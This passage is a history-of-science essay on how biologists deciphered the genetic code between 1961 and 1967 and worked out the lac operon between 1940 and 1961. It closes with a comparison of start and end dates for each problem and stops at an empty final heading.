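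Nirenberg and Matthaei also checked that the product was a chain of phenylalanine. It resisted the same acid treatment as authentic polyphenylalanine and dissolved in the same unusual solvent. They knew about the solvent only because Michael Sela, a visitor on the floor below, had once found it by mistake.

Nirenberg and Matthaei concluded that "one or more" uracils stood for phenylalanine, but did not determine how many bases a codon has. Together with evidence from frameshift mutations that codons have three bases, their result gave the first entry in the table, UUU. In a note added before publication, they reported that poly-C produced chains of proline, which added CCC to the table.

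### Missing lysine, and too much magnesium

Others had already tried artificial RNA. Mirko Beljansky spent a year in Severo Ochoa's laboratory at New York University trying to make an extract produce protein from poly-A, and Alfred Tissières tried the same thing in Watson's laboratory. Neither detected any protein. AAA codes for lysine, and a chain of lysine stays dissolved in trichloroacetic acid, which was used to make protein solid, so anyone who washed the solid and measured its radioactivity had already discarded the product. A chain of phenylalanine, by contrast, is insoluble in almost all solvents.

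Nirenberg told Harris that his own laboratory missed the activity of poly-A in the same way, and that Ochoa's group eventually found it by precipitating the protein differently. The poly-A tests in the 1961 paper could not have detected it anyway, because they used radioactive valine and phenylalanine. If Beljansky or Tissières had begun with poly-U, or had used a different precipitation method, one of them might well have read the first codon before Nirenberg and Matthaei.

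The success of poly-U also depended on ribosomes starting a protein without the usual start signal, which nobody understood in 1961. In a living bacterium, that signal is usually the codon AUG, where a special transfer RNA brings in a modified form of methionine. Kjeld Marcker and Frederick Sanger did not report the modified methionine until 1964.

Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, calls Nirenberg and Matthaei lucky because their extract contained double the usual amount of magnesium, which made a start signal unnecessary. The measurements support this. Their reaction mixture contained 10 millimoles of magnesium per litre (10 mM). Khorana's *Nucleic acid synthesis in the study of the genetic code* (1968) reports that most work on codons used 10 to 15 mM, which lets ribosomes start a chain without a proper signal. When his group lowered the concentration to 4 or 5 mM, only messages with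 a codon for the starting transfer RNA gave a prompt response. The more recent *Structural basis for +1 ribosomal frameshifting during EF-G-catalyzed translocation* treats 3.5 mM as close to the level in the cell. In an extract more like the cell, poly-U would probably have produced very little protein.

Biochemists still use more magnesium with poly-U than with a natural message. In the protocol in *Translation error clusters induced by aminoglycoside antibiotics*, ribosomes are mixed with poly-U at 20 mM magnesium and with a natural message at 7 mM.

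Nirenberg had chosen the concentration after spending about a year and a half varying every component of the mixture to get more protein out of it. He was lucky that a concentration suited to protein production in general also removed an obstacle he didn't know about.

### Messages in random order

With single-base RNA, researchers could decode at most four codons, and in practice they decoded three. Poly-G did not work as a message, apparently because it folds up on itself. Researchers next made RNA with mixed bases.

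Ochoa had a head start because he and Marianne Grunberg-Manago had discovered polynucleotide phosphorylase, an enzyme that joins bases into RNA in random order, and his laboratory had a stock of this RNA. Nirenberg learned that Ochoa's group was already using it when one of its members announced this after one of Nirenberg's talks. Robert Martin, another NIH scientist, put his own research aside and began making random RNA with Nirenberg that weekend. Nirenberg later visited Ochoa, hoping to divide up the problem, but the two laboratories went on competing.

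The order of bases in these chains is random, but the experimenter controls their proportions. If a chain has five As for every C, each position is A with probability 5/6 and C with probability 1/6. The frequency of any triplet is the product of the probabilities of its three bases. The last column below comes from the completed genetic code.

| Triplets | Frequency of each | Amino acids |
|---|---|---|
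| AAA | (5/6)³ = 57.9% | lysine |
| AAC, ACA, CAA | (5/6)² × (1/6) = 11.6% | asparagine, threonine, glutamine |
| ACC, CAC, CCA | (5/6) × (1/6)² = 2.3% | threonine, histidine, proline |
| CCC | (1/6)³ = 0.5% | proline |

The experimenter has to infer the last column from how much of each amino acid the extract builds into protein. Lysine should be the most common. If the extract adds about a fifth as much asparagine as lysine, asparagine's codon probably has two As and one C, since 11.6 is a fifth of 57.9. If it adds about a twenty-fifth as much histidine as lysine, histidine's codon probably has one A and two Cs.

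An amino acid's expected frequency is the sum of its codons' frequencies. Threonine should make up 11.6 + 2.3 = 13.9% of the protein, which suggests one codon of each mixed type. But a two-base codon, AC, would also have a frequency of (5/6) × (1/6) = 13.9%. The two predictions agree at every ratio of A to C, because ACA and ACC together are AC followed by either base. Nirenberg's group therefore reported that threonine had either two triplets or a doublet.

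They made five preparations with different proportions of A and C and compared the amounts of several amino acids with the predicted curves. The proportions had to vary because in a chain with equal amounts of A and C, all eight triplets have a frequency of 12.5%, so the amino acid amounts can't be used to work out which bases a codon contains. The results for histidine, asparagine and glutamine fitted codons of three bases, which agreed with the genetic evidence from phages.

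Varying the proportions of the bases in a random chain cannot reveal their order within a codon. AAC, ACA and CAA are equally frequent in any random chain, because the probability of each is the product of the same three numbers. Researchers using this method could therefore tell that asparagine and glutamine each had a codon with two As and a C, but not which of the three arrangements belonged to which.

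Together, the two laboratories assigned the base compositions of about 50 codons, and Nirenberg reported in 1968 that later experiments had confirmed 43 of them. Some results made no sense at the time. For example, random chains of U and G caused the extract to take up methionine, but the group had no triplet left to assign to it. Matthaei spent about a month looking for a contaminated amino acid and found none, so the group published the result without an explanation. One possible explanation is that such chains contain GUG, which Khorana's group later found can act as a start signal and bring in the modified methionine.

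Nirenberg et al. (1966) recalled that by the time of a large meeting at Cold Spring Harbor in 1963, most questions people raised about the code concerned the order of bases within codons.

### The triplet-binding test

The solution was to test which transfer RNA a ribosome binds, instead of making protein. A ribosome has to bind the transfer RNA carrying an amino acid before it can add that amino acid to a chain, and two research groups had found that poly-U makes ribosomes bind the transfer RNA for phenylalanine. Nirenberg wondered how short a message could be and still have this effect. If three bases were enough, he could use a single codon instead of a long RNA with a known sequence.

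*RNA Codewords and Protein Synthesis* (1964) described a test for which amino acid a short piece of RNA encodes. Marshall Nirenberg and Philip Leder, a young physician in his laboratory, mixed ribosomes with the RNA and with transfer RNA carrying a radioactive amino acid, then poured the mixture through a filter. Ribosomes stick to the filter, along with any transfer RNA bound to them, while free transfer RNA washes through. Radioactivity on the filter therefore means that the piece of RNA matches the amino acid.

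UUU made the transfer RNA for phenylalanine bind to ribosomes, but UU did not. For lysine, the amount of transfer RNA bound, after subtracting the background, was 0.01 with AA and 1.92 with AAA. Four or five As also gave 1.92. These results showed directly that a codon is three bases long.

The test could also distinguish different orders of the same bases, which experiments with random chains could not do. Of AAG, AGA and GAA, for example, only AAG made ribosomes hold the transfer RNA for lysine.

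But most of the 64 triplets did not exist in any laboratory, so the main problem became making them. Leder noticed an advertisement for the sixteen possible pairs of bases at $1,500 each. NIH bought the set, but only fifteen arrived, because US customs had used up the sixteenth in a test for drugs. The group had two ways to add a third base. Leder and three colleagues worked out how to do it with polynucleotide phosphorylase, the enzyme that had made the random chains. Merton Bernfield made about half the triplets with an enzyme that normally cuts RNA, using a reaction that Leon Heppel, an NIH biochemist, had mentioned in a single sentence of an old paper.

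Nirenberg and ten colleagues took about a year to make the 64 triplets and test each against twenty preparations of transfer RNA, a total of 1,280 combinations. In March 1965, *RNA Codewords and Protein Synthesis, VII* (Nirenberg, Leder and colleagues, 1965) added 26 triplets to the 19 the group had already described. Ochoa had left the field by then. According to Scientific American's *The Forgotten Code Cracker*, he stopped working on the code after a 1964 meeting where he presented more base compositions and Nirenberg, the next speaker, described the binding test.

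### Khorana's repeating messages

Khorana, whose laboratory at the University of Wisconsin tried the binding test on all 64 triplets, warned that the effects were often very small. Some triplets bound the wrong transfer RNA, and some genuine codons bound none. Researchers needed a second method to check the doubtful cases, preferably one in which the extract made protein.

Har Gobind Khorana was a chemist who specialised in building nucleic acids. His group could not make long RNA with a chosen sequence either, but it could make short pieces of DNA, ten to fifteen bases long, in which a pattern of two, three or four bases repeated. An enzyme that copies DNA extended these pieces into very long chains with the same pattern, and a second enzyme copied one strand into RNA. The repetition also helped because crude extracts contain enzymes that cut up RNA and protein, and every fragment of a repeating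 chain still has the same pattern.

Take the message in which U and C alternate:

UCUCUCUCUCUC → UCU CUC UCU CUC

In RNA that repeats the bases UC, the codons UCU and CUC alternate wherever the ribosome starts reading. Khorana's group found that the extract used only serine and leucine, in equal amounts, and joined them alternately, so one codon had to mean serine and the other leucine. The experiment could not show which was which, but the binding test could. UCU means serine and CUC means leucine.

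These messages also showed that codons have an odd number of bases. If the number were even, every codon in the UC message would be the same, and the extract would make a chain of a single amino acid rather than two alternating ones. This ruled out the six-base codons that Crick's group had been unable to exclude in 1961.

When a message repeats three bases, as in UUCUUCUUC, the codon that is read depends on where the ribosome starts. The ribosome reads UUC over and over from the first base, UCU from the second and CUU from the third. These messages generally produced three different chains, each made of a single kind of amino acid. This happened only because the extract again contained so much magnesium that ribosomes could start anywhere.

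Opinions differ on how much Khorana's work added. In the interview Harris published as *Translating the Code of Life*, Nirenberg said Khorana came in "very late in the game", when most of the sequences were already known. Nirenberg's laboratory had published 54 of the 64 before Khorana reported results with chemically made triplets. But Nirenberg was talking about a competitor, and who published first is only part of the question. The binding test sometimes gave false positives and false negatives, so it could not establish the table by itself. Khorana thought most of the code came from combining the binding test with the repeating messages, often with further evidence from living cells.

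### Codons that end the protein

Two of the three-base patterns gave two products instead of three. Repeated UAG contains the codons UAG, AGU and GUA, but UAG gave no product. The same was true of UGA in repeated AUG, which contains AUG, UGA and GAU. UAG and UGA are two of the three stop codons, which end the protein. Khorana's group also made four-base patterns in which every fourth codon was a stop. The extract produced only pieces three amino acids long from these patterns.

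The binding test was poorly suited to finding stop codons. Normal *E. coli* has no transfer RNA for them, so they showed no binding, but neither did some ordinary codons. The decisive evidence came from genetics. In 1964 Brenner and his colleagues studied mutations at different places in the gene for a protein in the head of phage T4. Each mutant made only the first part of the protein, and the length of that part depended on where the mutation lay, as expected if the mutation had turned an ordinary codon into a stop.

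Brenner's and Alan Garen's groups identified UAG and UAA as stop codons in 1965. Brenner, Crick and two colleagues identified UGA as the third in 1967. Biochemists soon found that proteins recognise these codons, instead of the transfer RNAs that recognise ordinary ones. In *E. coli*, one such protein recognises UAA and UAG, and another recognises UAA and UGA.

### Wobble

As the table filled up, researchers saw that codons for the same amino acid usually share their first two bases and differ only in the third. GCU, GCC, GCA and GCG all stand for alanine, for example, while UUU and UUC stand for phenylalanine. Experiments with purified transfer RNAs showed that a single kind could recognize one, two or three codons, so each codon does not need its own transfer RNA.

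Crick proposed an explanation in 1966, which he called wobble. A transfer RNA recognises a codon with three bases of its own, the anticodon. The first two bases of the codon pair strictly, A with U and G with C. At the third position the fit is looser, and some bases in the anticodon accept more than one partner:

| Base in the anticodon | Third base of the codon |
|---|---|
| C | G |
| U | A or G |
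| G | U or C |
| inosine | U, C or A |

Inosine, a modified base found in some transfer RNAs, allowed a clean test of the idea. Robert Holley and his colleagues had fully sequenced the yeast transfer RNA for alanine, the first nucleic acid ever sequenced, and had predicted that its anticodon was inosine, G, C. Codon and anticodon pair in opposite directions, so the anticodon's G and C match the C and G at positions two and one of the codon, and inosine faces the third base. If the idea was right, this transfer RNA should recognise GCU, GCC and GCA but not GCG. Holley gave Nirenberg and Leder a purified sample, and in the binding test it recognised exactly those three.

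Nearly all of this work used *E. coli*, so the table might have applied only to that bacterium. Nirenberg, Richard Marshall and Thomas Caskey repeated the binding test with transfer RNA from a clawed frog and from guinea pig liver, and in 1967 they reported almost identical results. The species differed mainly in how strongly their transfer RNA responded to particular codons. For example, mammalian transfer RNA for isoleucine recognised AUA well, while that from *E. coli* hardly responded to it.

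## How the lac operon was worked out, 1940 to 1961

Biochemists deciphered the genetic code using broken cells, but the lactose problem was about how living cells respond when their food changes. For years researchers could study this only indirectly, by giving bacteria different sugars, altering their genes and measuring what they produced. The work began with Monod's growth curves of 1940.

### Two-phase growth

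Monod first saw bacterial growth stop and restart on a mixture of sucrose and dextrin. He named the effect diauxie, from the Greek for double growth. *Diauxic Inhibition* (Blaiseau and Holmes, 2021) describes the experiments in his 1941 thesis, where he sorted sugars by how bacteria grew when he mixed each one with glucose. Growth was normal with the sugars he called A and came in two phases with those he called B.

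He then varied the proportions of glucose and sorbitol, a B sugar. The size of the first burst increased with the amount of glucose and that of the second with the amount of sorbitol, so the bacteria used up all the glucose before they started on the sorbitol.

Monod found that two-phase growth could not be due only to the cell always having the enzymes for glucose and needing time to make those for the other sugar. Bacteria he had already adapted to a B sugar still grew in two phases on the mixture, and even a short time on an A sugar removed an existing adaptation. He therefore had to explain both how a sugar causes the cell to make the enzyme for it and how glucose prevents this. The 1961 model explained only the first.

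In 1943 Monod proposed that the enzymes for different sugars all come from one precursor protein, which takes its final form when it binds a particular sugar. If glucose bound most of the precursor, little would be left for the other enzymes. This explained both effects, and it passed a test in 1945, when Monod reduced or even removed the inhibition by raising the proportion of the B sugar. By 1955 the tracer experiments had shown that the proposal was wrong.

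### Undigested inducers, constant producers and timed mating

Monod's group tested many galactosides, the family of compounds to which lactose belongs, to see which ones β-galactosidase could split and which ones induced the cell to produce the enzyme. Contrary to most biologists' expectations, the two properties did not go together. Methyl thiogalactoside, in which a sulphur atom replaces an oxygen, was a powerful inducer that the enzyme could not split. The enzyme split phenyl galactoside very well, but phenyl galactoside did not induce it at all. Lactose itself turned out not to be an inducer (the cell's natural inducer is a close relative, allolactose). Monod concluded that the inducer must act on some other, still unidentified component of the cell.

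Inducers that the cell cannot digest, such as thiogalactosides, also made experiments cleaner because their dose stays constant. Macmillan's *Discovery of the lac System* explains that the enzyme breaks down a natural inducer, so the dose falls while the experimenter is measuring its effect.

One of these compounds led to the discovery of the permease. In 1954 Georges Cohen and Howard Rickenberg gave bacteria a radioactive thiogalactoside to see where it went. It accumulated in normal bacteria that had been growing with an inducer, but not in mutants that could produce β-galactosidase yet could not live on lactose. These mutants lacked the permease, the protein that brings galactosides into the cell.

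Other mutants, called constitutive, made β-galactosidase whether or not an inducer was present. They also made the permease all the time, along with a third protein, transacetylase, whose use to the cell was unknown. Each of the three proteins had its own gene, so a single mutation was affecting the output of three genes. The group traced the mutation to a fourth gene close by, which they called i. The gene for β-galactosidase is called z, and the gene for the permease is called y. A plus sign marks the normal version of a gene. An i⁺ cell needs an inducer to make the three proteins, an i⁻ cell makes them without one, and a z⁻ cell cannot make working β-galactosidase.

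To find out what i does, the researchers wanted to put i⁺ and i⁻ in the same cell and see which prevailed. A bacterium normally has only one copy of each gene, but mating can supply a second. Jacob and Elie Wollman had shown that a male bacterium injects its chromosome into a female slowly, always starting from the same point in a given strain. Wollman thought of separating the mating pairs in a kitchen blender after different lengths of time. They could then tell when each gene enters by checking which genes had already crossed.

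The male passes on DNA but almost none of its other cell contents. A newly arrived gene is therefore surrounded by proteins and other molecules that the female's genes have produced, which is why the next experiment was informative.

### The mating experiment

Arthur Pardee came to Paris from Berkeley in 1957 for a sabbatical year. Mishra, in *The Genetic Control and Cytoplasmic Expression of 'Inducibility'*, dates Pardee's experiments with Jacob and Monod to 1957–1959. Biologists call them the PaJaMo experiment, after the three men's surnames.

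The main cross mated z⁺i⁺ males with z⁻i⁻ females without an inducer. Neither parent could make β-galactosidase, because the male needed an inducer and the female had no working z gene. Any enzyme therefore had to come from females that had received the male's genes. The reverse cross used z⁻i⁻ males and z⁺i⁺ females.

The three researchers first wanted to know whether z and i were really two genes, since the mutations lay so close together. They also had a hypothesis about constitutive mutants, which Yeh and Chen, in *Intervention as both Test and Exploration*, call the internal inducer model. On this view every cell needs an inducer to make the enzyme, and an i⁻ cell supplies its own. The researchers expected i⁻ to prevail over i⁺ when both were present. The hypotheses lead to different predictions for the two crosses without added inducer:

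| Hypothesis | z⁺i⁺ male, z⁻i⁻ female | z⁻i⁻ male, z⁺i⁺ female |
|---|---|---|
| z and i are one gene and affect only their own DNA | no enzyme | no enzyme |
| i⁻ supplies an internal inducer and prevails | enzyme from the start, without stopping | enzyme once the inducer has built up |
| i⁺ supplies a repressor | enzyme at first, then none | no enzyme |
| Observed | enzyme within minutes, stopping after about two hours | no enzyme |

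Only the repressor hypothesis fits both results. In the main cross, the z⁺ gene enters a cell that contains no repressor, so the cell starts making enzyme at once. The i⁺ gene enters at nearly the same time, but its product, the repressor, takes time to accumulate, and enzyme production stops once there is enough of it. In the reverse cross, the female's own i⁺ gene has filled the cell with repressor before the male's DNA arrives.

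Pardee, Jacob and Monod checked whether the cells had stopped making the enzyme for another reason, such as dying or losing the new genes. They added an inducer after production had stopped, and production resumed. In cells that had the inducer throughout, production never stopped. Qiao (2025), in *PaJoMo ZI Mutation Graph*, quotes their conclusion that the i gene controls a product that prevents synthesis of the enzyme when present in the cytoplasm (the contents of the cell around its DNA).

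The experiment refuted only the version of the internal inducer model in which i⁻ prevails, but Yeh and Chen treat the whole model as refuted. By their own account, the model also held that the i⁺ gene makes an enzyme that inactivates the internal inducer. If i⁻ is a broken copy of this gene, the females in the main cross would be full of internal inducer and would make β-galactosidase until the male's i⁺ gene had produced enough of the inactivating enzyme to remove the inducer. Adding inducer from outside would start production again. The experiment showed exactly this time course. The crosses proved that i⁺ has a product that spreads through the cell and eventually stops β-galactosidase production, but they could not show whether this product blocks the genes or removes something the genes need.

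### How Monod came to accept a repressor

Monod had wanted one explanation for all enzymes. In 1953 he and Melvin Cohn proposed that every enzyme needs an inducer, even the constitutive ones, whose inducer the cell makes for itself. He called this theory "generalized induction". To test it, he and Germaine Cohen-Bazire studied an enzyme that bacteria use to make the amino acid tryptophan. If the enzyme's raw material was its inducer, a similar molecule might block it and stop production of the enzyme. They tried tryptophan, which strongly inhibited production.

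They had found the first known case of repression, in which the end product of a pathway stops the cell from making the pathway's enzymes, though at the time the result seemed to support the theory. Monod later said it was discovered "as proof of a false hypothesis". After a conversation with Monod in Paris, Henry Vogel confirmed the same kind of effect with another amino acid, arginine, and named it repression.

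Until 1957 Monod also held on to the idea that an inducer must in some way match the structure of its enzyme. His group later found mutants whose β-galactosidase could not bind galactosides at all, yet galactosides still induced its production perfectly well.

Monod and Cohn had already discussed the right answer, though not very seriously, as a "theory of double bluff" in which an inducer works by inhibiting an inhibitor. When the first results of the mating experiment were in but their meaning was still unclear, Leo Szilard, a physicist turned biologist, proposed at a seminar in Paris that induction is the removal of repression. Monod recalled that his doubts were gone by the end of the talk, though Yeh and Chen describe him as slower to give up the internal inducer.

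The proposal also gave him the single mechanism he had been looking for. Buc (2015) points out in *A faith in the coherence of the living world* that the same kind of repressor can explain the responses to both lactose and tryptophan if the small molecule has opposite effects on it. An inducer disables the lactose repressor, whereas tryptophan enables the other repressor to work.

Philosophers disagree about how Pardee, Jacob and Monod arrived at the repressor. Kenneth Schaffner argued in the 1970s that they deduced it from their results, and that scientists use the same logic to find a theory as to justify it. Marcel Weber replied in a book on experimental biology that they arrived at it by analogy with the enzyme systems where repression was already known. Brigandt, reviewing the book in *Philosophical Issues in Experimental Biology*, agrees with Weber and repeats the qualification that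 a mechanism found in one system is not thereby likely in a very different one, so an analogy can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it. Fry (2024), in *The discovery of archaea*, gives the dispute as an example of a wider argument over whether discovery follows rules at all.

Weber seems right about the history, and Monod's recollections support him. A version of the internal inducer model also remained consistent with the data, so the conclusion cannot have been deduced from the data alone. Schaffner's account better describes the long paper that Jacob and Monod published in 1961. Buc calls that paper the first overall justification of the work, and notes that it presents the reasoning as tighter than it had been during the investigation.

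### The dormant phage

Jacob had come to the Pasteur Institute to study a different problem, the phages that lie dormant in some bacteria. A dormant phage's DNA sits in the bacterial chromosome, and the cell copies it along with its own DNA until a trigger such as ultraviolet light activates the phage. The phage then multiplies and bursts the cell. Lwoff's group worked on this at one end of a corridor, while Monod's group worked on β-galactosidase at the other. Both groups talked about "induction", but Jacob recalled that each was convinced the two phenomena had only the word in common.

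Jacob and Wollman had already crossed bacteria that carried a dormant phage with bacteria that did not. The phage became active and destroyed the cell in more than half of the matings where the male carried it, but stayed dormant when the female carried it.

One summer, while Monod was on holiday, Jacob realised that this was the same result as the mating experiment. A cell with a dormant phage contains a repressor that keeps the phage's genes off. When a male injects the phage's DNA into a female without the phage, the DNA enters a cell that has no repressor, just as the z gene does when a z⁺i⁺ male injects it. Qiao reports that Monod resisted the comparison when he returned but later accepted it.

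The comparison led Jacob and Monod to ask what the repressor acts on, and this led to new experiments. Jacob explained the reasoning with an image of two doors, each with its own radio receiver, and two transmitters that both send a signal keeping the doors shut. If one transmitter breaks, the other still keeps both doors shut, but if one receiver breaks, only its door opens. In the cell, the i gene is the transmitter and the repressor is the signal. There should also be a receiver, a stretch of DNA next to the genes it controls, and some mutations should damage it. Geneticists had known phage mutants of both kinds, transmitter and receiver, for years without understanding the difference, but nobody had yet found receiver mutants for lactose.

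To look for them, the group needed bacteria that kept two copies of the lactose genes permanently, because mated cells kept the second copy only temporarily. Jacob and Edward Adelberg made them using the sex factor, a small separate piece of DNA that governs mating and sometimes picks up a neighbouring part of the chromosome. A bacterium that receives a sex factor carrying the lactose genes has a second set of them, which it passes on to its descendants. Geneticists call such a cell a partial diploid.

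In *L'opéron*, Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (1960) began with a partial diploid that had two normal i genes and looked for mutants that produced the enzyme constantly. This was a good way to find damaged receivers, because a single broken i gene would have no visible effect while the other copy still made repressor. They found such mutants and named the receiver the operator, o. A damaged operator that no longer responds to the repressor is written oᶜ, for constitutive.

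### What the mutants show

The table gives the results for working β-galactosidase, first in a cell with one set of the genes and then in a partial diploid whose second set is entirely normal.

| Mutation | Single set, no inducer | Single set, inducer | With a normal set, no inducer | With a normal set, inducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | yes | no | yes |
| z⁻ | no | no | no | yes |
| i⁻ | yes | yes | no | yes |
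| iˢ | no | no | no | no |
| oᶜ | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Monod's group had predicted another mutation in the i gene, called iˢ or superrepressor. If the repressor has to recognise both the operator and the inducer, a mutation might spoil only its ability to recognise the inducer, so that the inducer could never remove it from the operator. The group found two such mutants, and *Superrepressors of the lac Operon* calls them the crucial genetic argument that the product of the i gene recognises inducers directly.

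With a single set of genes, i⁻ is indistinguishable from oᶜ, and z⁻ from iˢ. Adding a normal set separates them. i⁻ is recessive, meaning that its effect disappears when a normal copy of the gene is present. A normal operator in the added set does not make up for oᶜ. A normal z gene makes up for z⁻ but not for iˢ, because the altered repressor made by iˢ shuts down both copies of z.

This still does not show how each element acts. Both iˢ and oᶜ are dominant, meaning they have their effect even beside a normal copy, but for different reasons. To see the difference, the experimenter has to choose which set of genes contains the working z gene.

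In the partial diploid i⁻z⁺ / i⁺z⁻, where the slash separates the two pieces of DNA, the only working z gene sits beside a broken i gene. The cell still makes β-galactosidase only when there is an inducer, so the i⁺ gene must be controlling a z gene on the other piece of DNA. It can do this only through a product that travels through the cell. The effect of iˢ on both sets of genes also supports this conclusion. Geneticists say that an element like i acts in trans, or across.

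The operator behaves differently. Among partial diploids with normal i genes, oᶜz⁺ / o⁺z⁻ makes the enzyme without an inducer, but oᶜz⁻ / o⁺z⁺ needs one. The two cells contain the same versions of each gene and differ only in which z gene is next to the damaged operator. An operator must therefore affect only the DNA it is part of, which is called acting in cis.

Jacob, Perrin and colleagues measured the protein made by each of the two z genes in the same cell. They used z⁻ mutants whose protein no longer worked as an enzyme but could still be detected with antibodies. The z gene next to oᶜ was partly active without an inducer, while the one on the other piece of DNA was active only when an inducer was present.

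### One partial diploid in full

Here is a harder case, which also involves the permease gene y:

i⁻ o⁺ z⁺ y⁻ / i⁺ oᶜ z⁻ y⁺

Only the first piece of DNA can provide working β-galactosidase, and only the second can provide working permease.

The first piece has a broken i gene, but the second has a normal one, so the cell contains repressor, which reaches both pieces. When there is no inducer, the repressor binds to the normal operator on the first piece and shuts off the genes beside it, including z⁺, so the cell makes no β-galactosidase. The repressor cannot bind to the damaged operator on the second piece, so the genes there stay on. The z⁻ gene yields a useless protein and the y⁺ gene yields permease.

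Adding an inducer disables the repressor, so the first operator is free and the z⁺ gene comes on. The second piece continues as before. The cell therefore makes permease all the time but β-galactosidase only with an inducer, whereas a normal cell always makes the two together.

If operators acted through a product that spread through the cell, this split could not occur. If the normal operator released something that helped block genes, it would block the genes on both pieces, and both proteins would need an inducer. If the damaged operator released something that turned genes on, both proteins would be present all the time.

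### The model of 1961

Jacob, Perrin and colleagues called an operator together with the genes it controls an operon. In the complete model, the i gene directs the production of a repressor, which acts at the operator to keep the three genes beside it off. An inducer binds to the repressor and releases it from the operator, and all three genes turn on together. The model accounts for the constitutive mutants that had seemed to break the rule of one gene for one enzyme. It also explains why the genes for successive steps of a pathway are often side by side in bacteria.

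The researchers had inferred almost all of this from crosses and enzyme measurements. Nobody had isolated the repressor or knew what kind of molecule it was. Monod later compared himself to a police inspector who finds a body with a dagger in its back and deduces that there is a murderer, but not who it is. RNA seemed a natural candidate at first because it could pair with the operator's bases, but the repressor is a protein. Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill confirmed its action with purified material in 1966.

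### Messenger RNA

The mating experiment also showed that the females began to make β-galactosidase within a few minutes of receiving the z⁺ gene, and did so at close to the full rate from the start.

Most biologists then thought that a gene produces stable templates, probably the RNA in ribosomes, and that each ribosome makes one kind of protein. If so, enzyme production should speed up after a gene enters a cell, as ribosomes made by that gene accumulate, but it did not. Monica Riley, in Pardee's laboratory, tested whether cells could keep making the enzyme after losing the gene. She had male bacteria transfer DNA heavily labeled with radioactive phosphorus to females, where the phosphorus decayed and destroyed the z gene. The females lost the ability to make the enzyme, which they would have kept if the templates were stable.

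Whatever carries the information from the gene to the ribosome must therefore be short-lived. Pardee had suggested an unstable RNA in 1954 and more clearly in 1958, but Qiao notes that Jacob and Monod cited neither paper in 1961. The idea made little impression at first, and nobody asked a question when Jacob presented it in Copenhagen in 1959.

There was already some evidence for such a molecule. In 1957 Elliot Volkin and Lazarus Astrachan, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, had found an RNA in phage-infected bacteria that the cells made and broke down quickly, but they didn't recognize its significance. At an informal meeting in 1960, Jacob described the Paris results to Crick and Brenner, who suddenly realized that this RNA could be the missing intermediate and, by Jacob's account, leapt up and began talking at the same time.

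That June, Brenner and Jacob went to the California Institute of Technology to look for the intermediate with Matthew Meselson. They grew bacteria on heavy isotopes of nitrogen and carbon, which made the ribosomes denser than normal. Then they infected the bacteria with a phage, moved them to food containing the ordinary, lighter isotopes, and used a centrifuge to separate old ribosomes from new ones by density. The phage would need new, light ribosomes if each ribosome makes only one protein, but it could use the old, heavy ones if a ribosome can make any protein.

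The new RNA was short-lived and attached to the old heavy ribosomes, where the new phage protein also appeared. Meanwhile, François Gros, from the Pasteur Institute, had joined Watson's laboratory at Harvard, where they and their colleagues found the same kind of RNA in uninfected bacteria. Watson asked Brenner by telegram to delay his paper, so the two papers appeared one after the other in *Nature* in 1961.

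The mating experiment contributed to both problems. The bibliographical entry for its first short report, *Sur l’expression et le rôle des allèles “inductible” et “constitutif”* (1958), quotes the historian Horace Judson's view that the experiment broke an impasse in Crick and Brenner's thinking and led to the solution of the coding problem. Before it, they could not explain how the order of bases in a gene reached the place where the cell makes proteins. The discovery that a ribosome will translate whatever message it receives also explained why Matthaei's extract had translated poly-U, an RNA that no bacterium makes.

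## What counts as deciphered: start dates, end dates and what was left

By the end of 1961 biologists had a model of the lac operon and the first two entries in the codon table. Nirenberg's laboratory finished its work on the table about five years later, and Nirenberg moved to neurobiology, which he thought more challenging. Research on the lac operon has no comparable end date. In the 1990s laboratories were still correcting the explanation of how the operon works, and physicists are still working on the quantitative details.

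### Three grades of understanding

A completion criterion is a test, stated in advance, for when a system counts as deciphered. The genetic code had one as soon as biologists accepted that codons are triplets. The code would be deciphered when each of the 64 codons had been matched to an amino acid or a stop, and anyone could count how many remained.

Nobody set such a test for the lac operon, so its end date depends on which of three grades of understanding is required. The first is to know the system's logic, meaning which parts it has and how they act on each other, well enough to predict what happens when a part breaks. The second is to know its molecules too, meaning what the parts are made of and how they work. The third and most demanding is to predict its behaviour in numbers, for instance how much β-galactosidase a cell will make at a given concentration of lactose.

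By 1961 Jacob and Monod had worked out most of the logic of the lac operon. They had not isolated the repressor or the operator, and they could not calculate how tightly the repressor binds the operator.

Biochemists completed the codon table without knowing the atomic structure of the ribosomes they used, which remained unknown until 2000. With the table, anyone who has the sequence of a bacterial gene can predict the exact amino acid sequence of its protein. The table does not show how much of the protein the cell makes or how the chain folds, but those questions were never part of the coding problem.

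### How long each problem took

| Problem | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1953, double helix | 1961, triplets and first codons | 8 |
| Code | 1953, double helix | 1966, table announced as complete | 13 |
| Code | 1953, double helix | 1967, last stop codon identified | 14 |
| Code | 1961, poly-U | 1966, table announced as complete | 5 |
| Lac | about 1900, enzyme adaptation known | 1961, operon model | about 60 |
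| Lac | 1940, two-phase growth | 1961, operon model | 21 |
| Lac | early 1950s, easy test for β-galactosidase | 1961, operon model | about 10 |
| Lac | 1957, mating experiment begins | 1961, operon model | 4 |
| Lac | 1940, two-phase growth | 1966, repressor isolated | 26 |
| Lac | 1940, two-phase growth | 1973, operator sequenced | 33 |
| Lac | 1940, two-phase growth | 1996, structure of the repressor | 56 |

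The genetic code is usually said to have taken thirteen years to decipher, from the double helix in 1953 to the announcement of the full table in 1966. The National Library of Medicine's *Deciphering the Genetic Code, 1958-1966* also ends in 1966, although Brenner and Crick's group did not identify UGA as a stop codon until 1967. Starting from the poly-U experiment in 1961 would cut the total by more than half, but it would leave out the work that established what a codon is. Thirteen or fourteen years seems fair, since nobody could have posed the problem in this form before 1953.

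There is no equally natural figure for how long the lac operon took to decipher. Blaiseau and Holmes begin the story in 1940 with Monod's growth curves. *Mechanistic aspects of IPTG (isopropylthio-β-galactoside) transport across the cytoplasmic membrane* begins it in the 1950s with ONPG, an artificial compound that made β-galactosidase cheap and simple to measure. By that count, researchers identified the main components in less than a decade. *The Operon as a Conundrum of Gene Dynamics and Biochemical Constraints* dates the start of a new era in biology to June 1961, when Jacob and Monod's long paper appeared. That is also a reasonable end date for working out the operon's logic.

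Twenty-one years is a better estimate of how long it took to work out the logic of the lac operon than the shortest count, which runs from the mating experiment to the model. That count is misleading because Pardee, Jacob and Monod's experiment needed constitutive mutants and inducers that the cell cannot digest. Monod's group had spent years collecting these, mostly while pursuing theories that turned out to be wrong.

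### What the filled table left open

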